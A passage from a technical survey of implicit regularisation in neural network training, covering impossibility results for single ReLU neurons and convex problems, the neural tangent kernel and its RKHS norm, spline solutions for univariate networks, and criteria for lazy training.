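Vardi and Shamir also studied the smallest two-layer ReLU network, f(x; w, v) = v·σ(w·x), in which the output weight v is trained too. By the balancedness law from the previous section, ‖w‖² − v² stays constant. If training starts at w = 0 and v = ε, then v² = ‖w‖² + ε² throughout training, and in the limit of small ε the solution satisfies v = ‖w‖. For this network, a function R can therefore assign lower values to balanced weights than to unbalanced ones.

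However, R must again be constant on the balanced weights, except possibly at zero. A balanced pair (w, v) is determined by the product u = vw, which acts like the weight vector of a single neuron. The proof can then reuse the same data, rotations and rescalings, provided that the limits for g = 0 and g = 5 differ.

Vardi and Shamir did not prove that they differ, but assumed that, for small enough ε, training converges to zero loss in both cases, and that for g = 5 the final third coordinate of u tends to a negative number as ε goes to zero. To support this, they ran gradient descent with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and six values of ε from 1 down to 10⁻⁵. Every run reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁵, and the third coordinate for g = 5 appeared to settle at a negative value. Unlike the theorem for the single neuron, the theorem for this network therefore depends on an assumption, though one with good numerical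 support.

If the assumption is correct, no formula for two-layer ReLU networks of every width can express a general preference for small norms or sparse weights, since that preference would also have to appear at width one. Balancedness alone does not guarantee good performance on new data, because balanced weights can be arbitrarily large.

The result depends on the activation. According to Vardi, Azulay and colleagues found an explicit R for a network with one hidden leaky ReLU neuron, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU has a slope of zero.

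### Convex problems

An exact formula can fail even without a ReLU or a non-convex loss. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent on convex losses, where standard theory already guarantees that the algorithm does well on new data. They asked whether a regulariser could explain why it does well.

One of their examples has two weights and a half-line of minimisers, the points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The loss at w is

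½ min (δ₁² + δ₁δ₂ + δ₂²), where δ = w − (a, 1) and the minimum is over a ≥ 0.

The minimiser nearest the origin is (0, 1). At first, the minimum over a is at the endpoint a = 0, and the weights move from the origin in the direction (½, 1). Once they have moved far enough, the minimum is at a positive a and the gradient has no horizontal component, so w₁ stays fixed while w₂ rises to 1. With infinitely small steps, this switch happens at time log 3, and training ends at about (0.19, 1). Dauber and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a fixed step size also misses the nearest minimiser.

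On the simpler loss ½(w₂ − 1)², gradient descent from the origin converges to (0, 1). Both end points have zero loss on both functions, so R would have to be equal at them, as in the argument for p and q above. No strongly convex R (one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola) can meet this requirement, because R would be lower at the midpoint, which also has zero loss. By adjusting and rotating the half-line, Dauber and colleagues extended the result to every R that is non-constant away from zero and meets a mild continuity condition. The condition excludes artificial functions that penalise only scattered points the algorithm never reaches.

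Dauber and colleagues also let R depend on the data distribution, but not on the particular sample. In their construction, each example moves a few pairs of weights, each in one of two randomly chosen directions, and both directions lead to the same training loss. Different samples therefore produce solutions that are far apart but fit equally well. They proved that for any strongly convex R, with probability at least 0.1, some other point has a strictly lower R than the solution found and no greater training loss.

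For a general R, they considered the set of all points that do at least as well as the algorithm's solution on both training loss and R. With probability at least 0.1, this set is so large that, for some other convex problem, it would contain points that fit the sample perfectly but do poorly on new data. Knowing R is then not enough to explain why the algorithm generalises. This result requires the number of weights to be at least proportional to the number of examples. With far more examples than weights, every solution in a bounded region performs about as well on new data as on the training data, so the bound on the weights is enough to explain generalisation.

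Vardi and Shamir point out that these convex problems are specially constructed, whereas fitting a ReLU neuron is a standard learning problem. However, their theorem does not cover regularisers that depend on the data distribution.

### Smooth activations

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, look for general causes of these failures. They allow R to depend on the starting weights but not on the data. In what they call a full characterisation, the limit of training is the only minimiser of R over the zero-loss set. In a weak characterisation, it is a minimiser but need not be the only one, as in the definition of R used so far.

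Their two-point overlapping mechanism requires two datasets on which training from the same start reaches different limits, each with zero loss on both datasets. A full characterisation is then impossible, because R would have to be strictly lower at each limit than at the other. For a weak characterisation, R must be equal at both limits. The points p and q in the ReLU example are two such limits.

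The mechanism also occurs with the sigmoid activation σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Zhang and colleagues consider the network aσ(wx) with one-dimensional inputs and a single training example. For the example x = 1, y = 1, the zero-loss set is the curve a = 1 + e⁻ʷ. For x = 12.307, y = 1.4, it is a different curve, which crosses the first at about (w, a) = (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). Starting from (0.922, 2.868), gradient flow converges to the first crossing when trained on the first example and to the second crossing when trained on the second.

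The sigmoid is strictly monotonic, so without the output weight a, training would end at the nearest zero-loss point. Training a as well makes the zero-loss sets curved, so they can cross twice. This example rules out only a full characterisation, since a non-constant R could still have equal values at these two points. To force R to be constant over larger sets, Zhang and colleagues construct special activation functions. A training path depends on the activation only at the values that w·x takes along it, so they can choose the rest of the function for the next dataset. These activations can have any finite degree of smoothness, but people don't use them in practice.

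The one-point overlapping mechanism requires several datasets for which training from the same start reaches the same limit from different directions. Suppose that R is differentiable and each dataset has one example. If the limit minimises R over each dataset's zero-loss set, the gradient of R at the limit must be perpendicular to all of these sets. When the sets have enough independent perpendicular directions, the gradient must be zero.

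Zhang and colleagues show this with the softplus activation σ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU. They start training at (w, a) = (0.3, 1) on four separate datasets, each with one input x (0.6, 1.0, 1.4 or 1.8) and the label −σ(0.3x). On every dataset, w moves away from 0.3 and then returns, while a falls from 1 to −1, so training always ends at (0.3, −1). The squared distance from the start cannot be the regulariser, because its gradient at that point is non-zero.

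This mechanism rules out every differentiable, strongly convex R for any activation that is positive, differentiable and strictly increasing. The result holds for two-layer networks of any width, but the construction uses only one training example at a time. Zhang and colleagues do not know how to extend it to more examples or more layers.

### What the theorems leave open

All of these theorems require R to work for every dataset, so one family of datasets where it fails rules it out. A formula may still hold for data of a particular kind. For example, if a single ReLU neuron starts at zero and the inputs are orthogonal, training ends at the minimum-norm solution. An example with label 0 starts with w·x = 0, and the other examples cannot change this product, so that example never changes the weights. Vardi reports a similar result by Boursier and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks with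 orthogonal inputs, under certain assumptions about the initial weights. Random inputs in very high dimension are nearly orthogonal, and training on them can also end close to the minimum-norm solution.

Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for regularisers that are approximate, like their factor-of-two bound, or that depend simply on the data. In the counterexample, a data-dependent regulariser would need information about g, because g determines where training stops on the half-line. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a data-independent function might still give partial information about the solution, or that several functions together might describe training better than one. They leave open whether the dependence on data helps networks generalise.

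## How does linearising a wide network give a formula for what it learns?

The proof for linear regression requires the output to be linear in the weights, which isn't true of a nonlinear network. But if training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order expansion around the starting weights approximates the network well, and this expansion is linear in the weights. We can then use the same proof to find the function that training selects. The weights of a very wide network can stay this close to their starting values if they are suitably scaled.

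### The linearised network

Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and let ∇f(x; θ) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The linearised network is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The linearised network is a linear regression model with ∇f(x; θ₀) as its input, the displacement θ − θ₀ as its weights, and the initial residual y − f(x; θ₀) as its label. So if gradient flow on this model reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss point nearest to θ₀.

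The linearised network's output is still a nonlinear function of x. For a ReLU neuron that contributes c·σ(a·x), the derivative with respect to c is σ(a·x). The gradient with respect to a is cx if the neuron is active on x, and zero otherwise. Linearising a ReLU network therefore freezes its activation pattern (which neurons are active on which examples) at the start of training. The counterexample for a single ReLU neuron relied on a change in this pattern.

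### The tangent kernel

Following the outputs instead of the weights gives a formula for the trained function itself. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ) be the residual on example i. For the squared loss, gradient flow on the original network is dθ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), and the chain rule gives

df(x; θ)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

The function K, called the tangent kernel, determines how strongly a training step on the input x′ changes the output on x. The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but K depends on the current weights, so in general we cannot solve the equation without also tracking the weights.

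In the linearised network, K keeps its initial value. Let H be the matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ), and let r be the vector of residuals. Then

dr/dt = −Hr, so r(t) = exp(−Ht) r(0).

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the residual shrinks like exp(−λt). If H is invertible, all the residuals tend to zero. Integrating the output equation over time gives the trained function at any input:

f(x; θ(∞)) = f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ r(0),

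where k(x) is the vector with entries K(x, xᵢ). This formula requires only the initial function, the initial kernel and the data.

### The infinite-width limit

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the tangent kernel becomes constant in a particular infinite-width limit. They studied fully connected networks whose initial weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of neurons that feed into it, which keeps the sums from growing with the width.

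The theorem has two parts. First, the tangent kernel at the start of training is random, but it converges to a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. The NTK depends only on the depth, the activation and the scale of the initial weights and biases. Second, in the same limit, the tangent kernel stays equal to the NTK during training with the squared loss, over any fixed length of time.

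The proof takes the widths to infinity one layer after another. Its second part also requires an activation with a bounded second derivative, which formally excludes ReLU. Jacot and colleagues expected this assumption to be unnecessary and used ReLU networks in their experiments. They also proved that H is invertible when the inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere, the activation is not a polynomial, and the network has at least one hidden layer.

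A two-layer ReLU network shows why the randomness disappears. Take f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with m hidden neurons and all weights drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. At the start, its tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = (2/m) Σⱼ [ σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + vⱼ² 1ⱼ(x) 1ⱼ(x′) x·x′ ],

where 1ⱼ(x) is 1 if neuron j is active on x and 0 otherwise. This is an average over m independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give the limit explicitly. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, the output weights contribute

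κ₁ = (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/π,

and the hidden weights contribute κ₀ cos φ, where κ₀ = (π − φ)/π is twice the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The NTK is the sum,

K = (sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ)/π.

For inputs of length 1, K equals 2 if they are identical, 1/π if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. For inputs of other lengths, K is the value for length-1 inputs at the same angle, multiplied by ‖x‖‖x′‖.

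### The RKHS norm

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) whose matrix on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. The tangent kernel meets this condition because it is an inner product. Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains all weighted sums h(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, zⱼ), for any choice of points zⱼ, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a weighted sum is given by

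‖h‖² = Σᵢⱼ cᵢ cⱼ K(zᵢ, zⱼ).

For the tangent kernel, this norm is a distance in weight space. Moving the weights of the linearised network by δ changes its output by h(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·δ. Several displacements may produce the same change h, and ‖h‖ is the length of the shortest one. The norm also limits how quickly h can vary, since the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖∇f(x; θ₀) − ∇f(x′; θ₀)‖.

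A function with a small norm therefore takes similar values at inputs with similar weight-gradients.

Training the linearised network moves the weights by the shortest displacement that fits the data. The trained function is therefore the initial function f₀ plus the correction h with the smallest RKHS norm among those with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) for every i. This correction is h(x) = k(x)ᵀH⁻¹r(0), and its squared norm is r(0)ᵀH⁻¹r(0). The regulariser is R(f) = ‖f − f₀‖, measured in the RKHS norm. It depends on the starting weights through both f₀ and K, but not on the labels.

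The initial function f₀ remains in the infinite-width limit. Jacot and colleagues note that it is then a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. For the two-layer network above, the initial output on an input of length 1 has variance 1. Training corrects f₀ at the training inputs, but part of its randomness remains elsewhere. Theorists often remove this randomness with an antisymmetric initialisation, which pairs each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output weight, so that f₀ = 0.

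### An example with two training inputs

Suppose the kernel matrix of two training inputs is

H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The two-layer NTK gives this matrix for two inputs of length 1 at an angle of about 57.5°. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. Suppose also that f₀ = 0.

If the labels are (1, 1), the squared norm of the correction is yᵀH⁻¹y = 2/3, and the residuals shrink like exp(−3t). If the labels are (1, −1), the squared norm is 2, and the residuals shrink like exp(−t). At t = 1, about 5% of the initial residual remains for the first pair of labels and about 37% for the second. The two inputs are similar under the kernel, so fitting equal labels takes a smaller change in the weights than fitting opposite ones.

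The label vector (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Training fits the two halves at different rates, so the output on the second input starts at its correct value of 0, rises to about 0.19 at t = 0.55, and then returns to 0.

The formula also predicts the trained network's output on new inputs. For an input of length 1 halfway between the two training inputs, the kernel with each training input is about 1.63. The network outputs about 1.08 on this input if the training labels are (1, 1), and 0 if they are (1, −1). If f₀ is random instead of zero, the output for labels (1, 1) varies with the starting weights even at infinite width, with a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.18.

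In real data, the eigenvalues can differ much more. Jacot and colleagues used a network of width 10,000 to estimate the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits. In units that average over the images, they were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant function, so training in the linearised regime fits a shift common to all the labels about 40 times as fast as any other pattern. Stopping early leaves the patterns with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted, which can help when those patterns are mainly noise.

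A penalty on the weights has a related effect. *Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) adds the term ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss and proves that a sufficiently wide network still stays close to its linearisation. In the formula for the trained function, H⁻¹ becomes (H + βI)⁻¹. With β = 1, the network in the example would output (0.75, 0.75) after training on the labels (1, 1), but only (0.5, −0.5) after training on (1, −1). Statisticians use the same formula to predict from noisy labels with a Gaussian process, where β is the noise variance. The implicit bias without a penalty corresponds to β = 0, which means the labels are assumed to be exact.

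### One-dimensional inputs and splines

For a network with one real input, the RKHS norm can be interpreted simply as a penalty on curvature. One such network is f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢx − bᵢ), with n neurons, where each wᵢ starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output weights aᵢ start with size of order 1/√n, with no separate scaling factor.

In this arrangement, the standard parametrisation, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to wᵢ and bᵢ are proportional to aᵢ and so of order 1/√n, while those with respect to aᵢ are of order 1. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved that with one step size for all the weights, training a very wide network of this kind gives nearly the same function as training only its output weights. The kernel is then just the output weights' contribution, whereas in the scaling of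 Jacot and colleagues every layer contributes.

Each neuron adds a kink to the function at its breakpoint, the value of x where wᵢx = bᵢ. Let p(x) be the density of the breakpoints, and suppose that training changes the output weight of each neuron with breakpoint x by α(x)/n. A short interval of length dx contains about n p(x) dx breakpoints, and each one changes the slope by α(x)/n. The correction h therefore has second derivative

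h″(x) = p(x) α(x).

The squared length of the weight change is the sum of (α/n)² over all the neurons, or

(1/n) ∫ α(x)² p(x) dx = (1/n) ∫ h″(x)²/p(x) dx.

Training minimises this length, so it favours corrections with little curvature. The same curvature adds less length where the network starts with many breakpoints, because many neurons can share the change.

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, derived a penalty of this form for training in the linearised regime. They found that, for suitable uniform initialisations, the solution is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at the training inputs. In the feature-learning regime, by contrast, they found that the breakpoints move and gather at training inputs, producing functions closer to straight segments. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020)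 also describes the linearised solution as a natural cubic smoothing spline.

Jin and Montúfar allowed more general distributions of the initial weights. Their theorem uses the penalty ∫ (f″ − f₀″)²/ζ dx, where the weight ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³ q(w, −wx) dw depends on the joint density q of the initial input weights and biases. (Their neurons add the bias rather than subtract it.) The trained network is within order 1/√n of the function that minimises this penalty.

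The distribution of the input weights and biases can strongly affect how curvature is penalised. If both are Gaussian with variance 1, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so the same curvature is penalised 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0. If they are independent and uniform on (−A, A) and (−B, B), ζ is constant for |x| ≤ B/A. For data in that range and f₀ = 0, the minimiser is the natural cubic spline, which continues as a straight line beyond the outermost data points.

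Jin and Montúfar also described the function during training. After t steps, it is approximately a smoothing spline, which balances the squared error on the data against the curvature penalty. The weight on the penalty is proportional to 1/t, so the function's difference from f₀ starts out nearly straight and bends more as training continues.

### The cost of a straight line

The curvature penalty is only part of the RKHS norm. The derivation above assumed that two neurons with the same breakpoint but opposite input weights change by the same amount. If they change by opposite amounts, their kinks cancel and leave a straight line, because σ(x − c) − σ(c − x) = x − c. The network must move its weights to produce this line, so the line contributes to the RKHS norm even though it has no curvature.

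Jin and Montúfar dealt with this by subtracting a suitable line from the labels before training. Their theorem guarantees that such a line exists, and they argue that the result also approximately describes training on the original labels. Liang and Montúfar (2024) call this adjustment intractable and remove the need for it in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*. They point out that earlier papers on cubic splines overlooked the issue. According to them, Williams and colleagues implicitly considered only functions with particular boundary conditions, while *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* relied on an incorrect assumption about the initial breakpoints.

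The complete penalty follows from splitting the correction h into two parts, a combination of absolute-value functions |x − c| and a straight line ux + v. For input weights of ±1 and a symmetric distribution of biases b, training minimises

∫ h″(x)²/p(x) dx + 4u² + 4v²/E[b²],

where E[b²] is the average squared bias at the start. Liang and Montúfar write the last two terms using the slopes and values of h. For example, 2u is the sum of the slopes of h at plus and minus infinity, so the second term favours opposite slopes at the two ends.

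Even with two training points, the natural cubic spline can differ from the function that minimises the complete penalty. Suppose the biases are uniform on [−2, 2], f₀ = 0, and the training points are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The natural cubic spline through these points is the constant function 1, which has no curvature, but its intercept adds 4/E[b²] = 3 to the penalty. The minimum penalty is 4/3, attained by a U-shaped function with a value of about 0.92 at x = 0 and 1.28 at x = ±2.

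If both labels were 0, the trained function would be 0 everywhere. Adding 1 to the labels therefore changes the shape of the solution rather than only raising it by 1. Liang and Montúfar observed this in networks with 4,860 hidden neurons, trained on five copies of a dataset that differed only by a vertical shift. The trained network matched the natural cubic spline only for particular labels. They show that adding a direct connection ux + v from input to output, trained at a much higher learning rate than the other weights, effectively removes the penalty on the line and leaves only the curvature penalty.

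For inputs with several coordinates, Jin and Montúfar proved a similar result, again after subtracting a linear function from the labels. The penalty now measures curvature across hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional version of breakpoints. If the input weights are uniform on the unit sphere and the biases are uniform on a wide enough interval, the solution is a polyharmonic spline,

f(x) − f₀(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖³ + u·x + v,

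where the coefficients satisfy Σⱼ λⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ = 0. With one coordinate, this is the natural cubic spline. The number of coefficients depends on the number of training examples and input coordinates, but not on the number of weights in the network.

### Inputs on a sphere and frequencies

When all the inputs have length 1, we can describe the RKHS norm by frequency. Spherical harmonics are the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle, and their degree k plays the role of frequency. Bietti and Mairal expanded the two-layer NTK in these functions. If a function has coefficients a_{k,j}, where j numbers the harmonics of degree k, its squared norm is

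‖h‖² = Σ a_{k,j}²/μₖ,

where μₖ is the eigenvalue of the kernel at degree k. They proved that for inputs with p coordinates, the non-zero eigenvalues decay like k⁻ᵖ. The cost of a component with a fixed coefficient therefore grows like kᵖ, and training in the linearised regime prefers low frequencies.

On a circle (p = 2), we can calculate the eigenvalues by integrating the kernel against cos kφ. For even k, the result is

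μₖ = (2/π²) [1/(k + 1)² + 1/(k − 1)² − 1/(k² − 1)].

| Frequency k | μₖ, all weights trained | μₖ, only output weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |

If the training inputs are dense and evenly spread around the circle, the eigenvalues also determine the relative speeds of learning. A network with all its weights trained then fits a component of frequency 2 about 46 times as fast as one of frequency 8. If only the output weights are trained, the ratio is 441. Bietti and Mairal found the same difference in every dimension. When the hidden weights are not trained, the eigenvalues decay at least as fast as k⁻ᵖ⁻², so the preference for low frequencies is stronger.

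The eigenvalues are zero at every odd degree from 3 upwards because these networks have no biases. Since σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, each neuron's output is a linear function plus an even function (one with the same value at x and −x). The same is true of its gradients with respect to the weights, so no combination of these functions can produce an odd harmonic of degree 3 or more. Bietti and Mairal note that adding biases may remove these zeros.

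Training the hidden weights enlarges the space of functions but weakens the guarantee of smoothness. If only the output weights are trained, a function of norm 1 changes by at most about φ between two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle φ. If all the weights are trained, the bound is about √(2φ/π). At an angle of 0.01, the function can then change by about 0.08 instead of 0.01, and functions in the space can be arbitrarily steep over short distances. Bietti and Mairal suggest that the larger space may help when data are plentiful, while smoother kernels may be better when data are scarce.

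A function must still be quite smooth to belong to the RKHS when the input dimension p is high. An even function belongs if it has bounded derivatives up to an order of at least p/2, which is 392 for images with 784 pixels. This condition is not necessary, but it shows how restrictive a small RKHS norm can be when there are many input coordinates.

### The effect of depth

Depth changes the kernel through a recursion. For ReLU networks without biases and inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, start with S₀ = K₀ = cos φ. Each hidden layer then gives

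S_ℓ = κ₁(S_{ℓ−1}) and K_ℓ = S_ℓ + K_{ℓ−1} κ₀(S_{ℓ−1}),

where κ₀ and κ₁ are the functions defined earlier, now evaluated at the angle whose cosine is S_{ℓ−1}. The term S_ℓ comes from training the output weights, and the other term comes from training the earlier layers. With one hidden layer, the recursion gives the two-layer NTK.

On the circle, adding a second hidden layer lets the network learn odd frequencies even without biases. With two hidden layers, the eigenvalues for large k approach 3.5/(π²k²) when k is even and 2.5/(π²k²) when k is odd. With one hidden layer, the eigenvalues approach 2/(π²k²) for even k and are zero for odd k. The decay rate is still k⁻² because it depends on the kernel's behaviour near φ = 0 and φ = π, where both kernels have a kink. The extra layer therefore changes the relative penalties on different frequencies, but the penalty still grows with frequency at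 the same rate.

Bietti and Mairal also derived the NTK of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. They proved that if the network averages over neighbouring positions, its weight-gradients change only a little when the image is slightly shifted or distorted. Functions with a small norm in the NTK's function space therefore give similar outputs for slightly distorted copies of an image. As with smoothness, this guarantee is weaker than the one for a network in which only the last layer is trained.

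### Other training algorithms

The same approach can describe algorithms other than gradient flow. Liang and Montúfar applied mirror flow, which earlier described the diagonal network, directly to the weights of a wide network. Mirror flow is defined by a convex function called the potential. In linear regression, different potentials usually lead to different solutions. But for wide two-layer networks, they proved that a broad class of potentials leads to the same function as gradient flow. This happens because each weight moves by at most order 1/√n, and any smooth potential is nearly quadratic over such a short distance.

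The shape of the potential matters again if it magnifies these small movements. Liang and Montúfar multiplied each weight's displacement by n before applying a convex function g to it. For networks with the activation |z| and one-dimensional inputs, training then minimises

∫ D(h″(x)/(2p(x))) p(x) dx, where D(z) = g(z) − g(0) − g′(0)z.

With g(z) = z², this is again the squared curvature penalty. With g(z) = z⁴ + z², the penalty weighs large curvatures disproportionately more, so the solution spreads its curvature more evenly. Doubling h does not multiply this penalty by a fixed factor, so the penalty cannot be a power of any norm, including an RKHS norm. The weights still barely move, but the kernel that governs the outputs includes the curvature of the potential and can change during training. The proof requires g to contain a large enough multiple of z², although the formula also matched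 experiments with a moderate multiple.

For ordinary gradient descent, the RKHS norm remains the standard description of the linearised regime. In its review of earlier work, *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) contrasts this regime with those in which the features change, where researchers know much less about convergence and implicit bias.

### Consistency with the impossibility theorem

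Vardi and Shamir proved that no non-trivial regulariser describes a single ReLU neuron trained from zero. The RKHS formula is consistent with this result because it applies to very wide networks whose hidden weights start well away from zero. In such a network, many neurons fit the data together, so each neuron's weights change only slightly and few neurons switch on or off, whereas a single neuron has to fit the data alone.

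In their counterexample, the tangent kernel of the neuron at w = 0 is x·x′, so the linearised model is ordinary linear regression. As the previous section showed, linear regression ends at a different point from the neuron because it keeps the third example active.

The order in which we choose the data and the width also matters. The infinite-width results fix a dataset and then require a network wide enough for it, whereas Vardi and Shamir fix the network and require one function R to work for every dataset. Their proof multiplies the labels by arbitrarily large factors. In a linearised network with f₀ = 0, multiplying the labels by 100 also multiplies the weight displacement by 100, so at any fixed width, large enough labels move the weights too far for the expansion around θ₀ to remain accurate.

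A regulariser such as ‖w‖ would depend only on the trained network's weights, whereas the RKHS norm measures how far the learned function is from the initial one, in a space that the initial weights determine. A wide network with large weights and a complicated output can still have R = 0 if it started that way and already fitted the data.

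## Under what conditions does the linear approximation hold throughout training?

Every differentiable network stays close to its linearisation for a short time after training starts. The RKHS formula describes the trained network only if the network stays close to its linearisation until training ends. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training and derives a test for it that uses only quantities computed at the starting weights.

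### The criterion

The linear approximation holds if training can remove most of the loss L before the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights change much. Let F(θ) be the vector of outputs on the n training inputs, J its matrix of first derivatives at θ₀, and F″ its array of second derivatives. A small gradient step of size η lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖², a fraction η‖∇L‖²/L of its value. It also moves the weights a distance η‖∇L‖, so J changes by a fraction of at most about η‖∇L‖‖F″‖/‖J‖.

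The second fraction divided by the first is L‖F″‖/(‖∇L‖‖J‖). For the squared loss, L = ½‖F − y‖², and ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖J‖‖F − y‖. Leaving out the factor ½, the ratio is

ρ = ‖F(θ₀) − y‖ ‖F″‖ / ‖J‖²,

the initial error times the second derivative, divided by the squared first derivative. Chizat and colleagues showed that training is lazy when ρ is much smaller than 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with a large ρ may still stay close to its linearisation.

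### An example with two weights

The model f = uv, trained on a single label of 1 from the starting point (u, v) = (s, 0), has an initial error of 1. Its gradient there is (v, u) = (0, s), which has length s, and its matrix of second derivatives has norm 1, so ρ = 1/s².

The linearised model is f = sv. Only v affects its output, so training moves v to 1/s and leaves u at s.

In the original model, u² − v² keeps its initial value s² by the balancedness law. The tangent kernel is K = u² + v², and (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², so

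K = √(s⁴ + 4f²).

When f reaches 1, the kernel has grown from s² to √(s⁴ + 4), or by a factor of √(1 + 4ρ²).

| s | ρ | Kernel, start to end | Linearised limit | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 to 100.02 | (10, 0.1) | (10.00, 0.10) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 2.24 | (1, 1) | (1.27, 0.79) |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 to 2.00 | (0.1, 10) | (1.00, 1.00) |

All these limits satisfy uv = 1, so in this model the approximation error changes the weights but not the final prediction, whereas in the diagonal linear network it changes both. For the earlier example with input (2, 1) and label 5, the criterion gives ρ = 1/(2α²), which is 0.005 for α = 10, 0.5 for α = 1 and 5,000 for α = 0.01. On the new input (0, 1), the trained networks predicted 1.00, 0.92 and 0.02 respectively, while the linearised network predicts 1 for every α.

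### Rescaled models and training time

Chizat and colleagues showed that a change of scale can make almost any model lazy, whatever its width. Multiply the output by a constant c, and divide the loss by c², which affects only the speed of gradient flow. The criterion becomes

ρ = (1/c) ‖cF(θ₀) − y‖ ‖F″‖ / ‖J‖².

If the initial output is zero, ρ falls as 1/c. In the model uv, increasing s from 1 to 10 has the same effect on ρ as setting c = 100.

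How long the approximation lasts depends on the loss and the tangent kernel. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the initial output is zero and the loss has a Lipschitz gradient, the outputs of the original and linearised models differ by at most order 1/c over a fixed training time T. However, the constant in this bound can grow exponentially with T.

For the squared loss, the bound grows only quadratically in T. The gap relative to the initial error is at most about N²ρ, where N = T‖J‖² is roughly the number of gradient steps of the largest safe size. This bound can be very loose: in the example with s = 10, it is 0.04 at N = 2, while the actual gap never exceeds about 0.00002.

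A bound that does not grow with time needs a strongly convex loss, such as the squared loss, and an invertible tangent kernel matrix JJᵀ. Let σ² be the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix at the start. While the weights stay within a distance σ/(2‖F″‖) of θ₀, the smallest eigenvalue is at least σ²/4, so the error shrinks exponentially. The weights can then travel a total distance of at most 8‖J‖‖F(θ₀) − y‖/σ². If this is less than σ/(2‖F″‖), they never leave the region. In terms of ρ, the requirement is

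ρ < (σ/‖J‖)³/16.

Here ‖F″‖ must bound the second derivatives throughout the region. Under this condition, the error tends to zero. If the initial output is also zero, the gap between the two models stays of order 1/c for all time. The condition can be much stricter than ρ < 1, because σ can be far smaller than ‖J‖.

A model with too few weights to fit every label can also train in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues proved that it then converges to a local minimum, which may not be global.

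### Why wide networks become linear

In a standard wide network, ρ is small even though nobody rescales the output. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, traced this to the Hessian of the output with respect to the weights. Consider a network with one real input,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼx),

where each vⱼ is fixed at +1 or −1, each wⱼ starts as a Gaussian with variance 1, and σ is smooth. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is vⱼσ′(wⱼx)x/√m, so the squared length of the gradient is

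(1/m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼx)² x².

Like the tangent kernel in the previous section, this average tends to a positive constant as m grows. The second derivative with respect to wⱼ is vⱼσ″(wⱼx)x²/√m, and all mixed derivatives are zero because each wⱼ affects only its own neuron. The Hessian is therefore diagonal, so its norm is its largest entry in absolute value, which is at most a constant divided by √m.

The gradient stays large because all m neurons contribute to its norm, whereas the norm of this Hessian depends on a single neuron. With tanh activation and x = 1, the squared gradient norm tends to about 0.46 as m grows, and the Hessian norm is at most 0.77/√m. With an initial error of 1, ρ is at most about 0.17 at width 100 and 0.017 at width 10,000.

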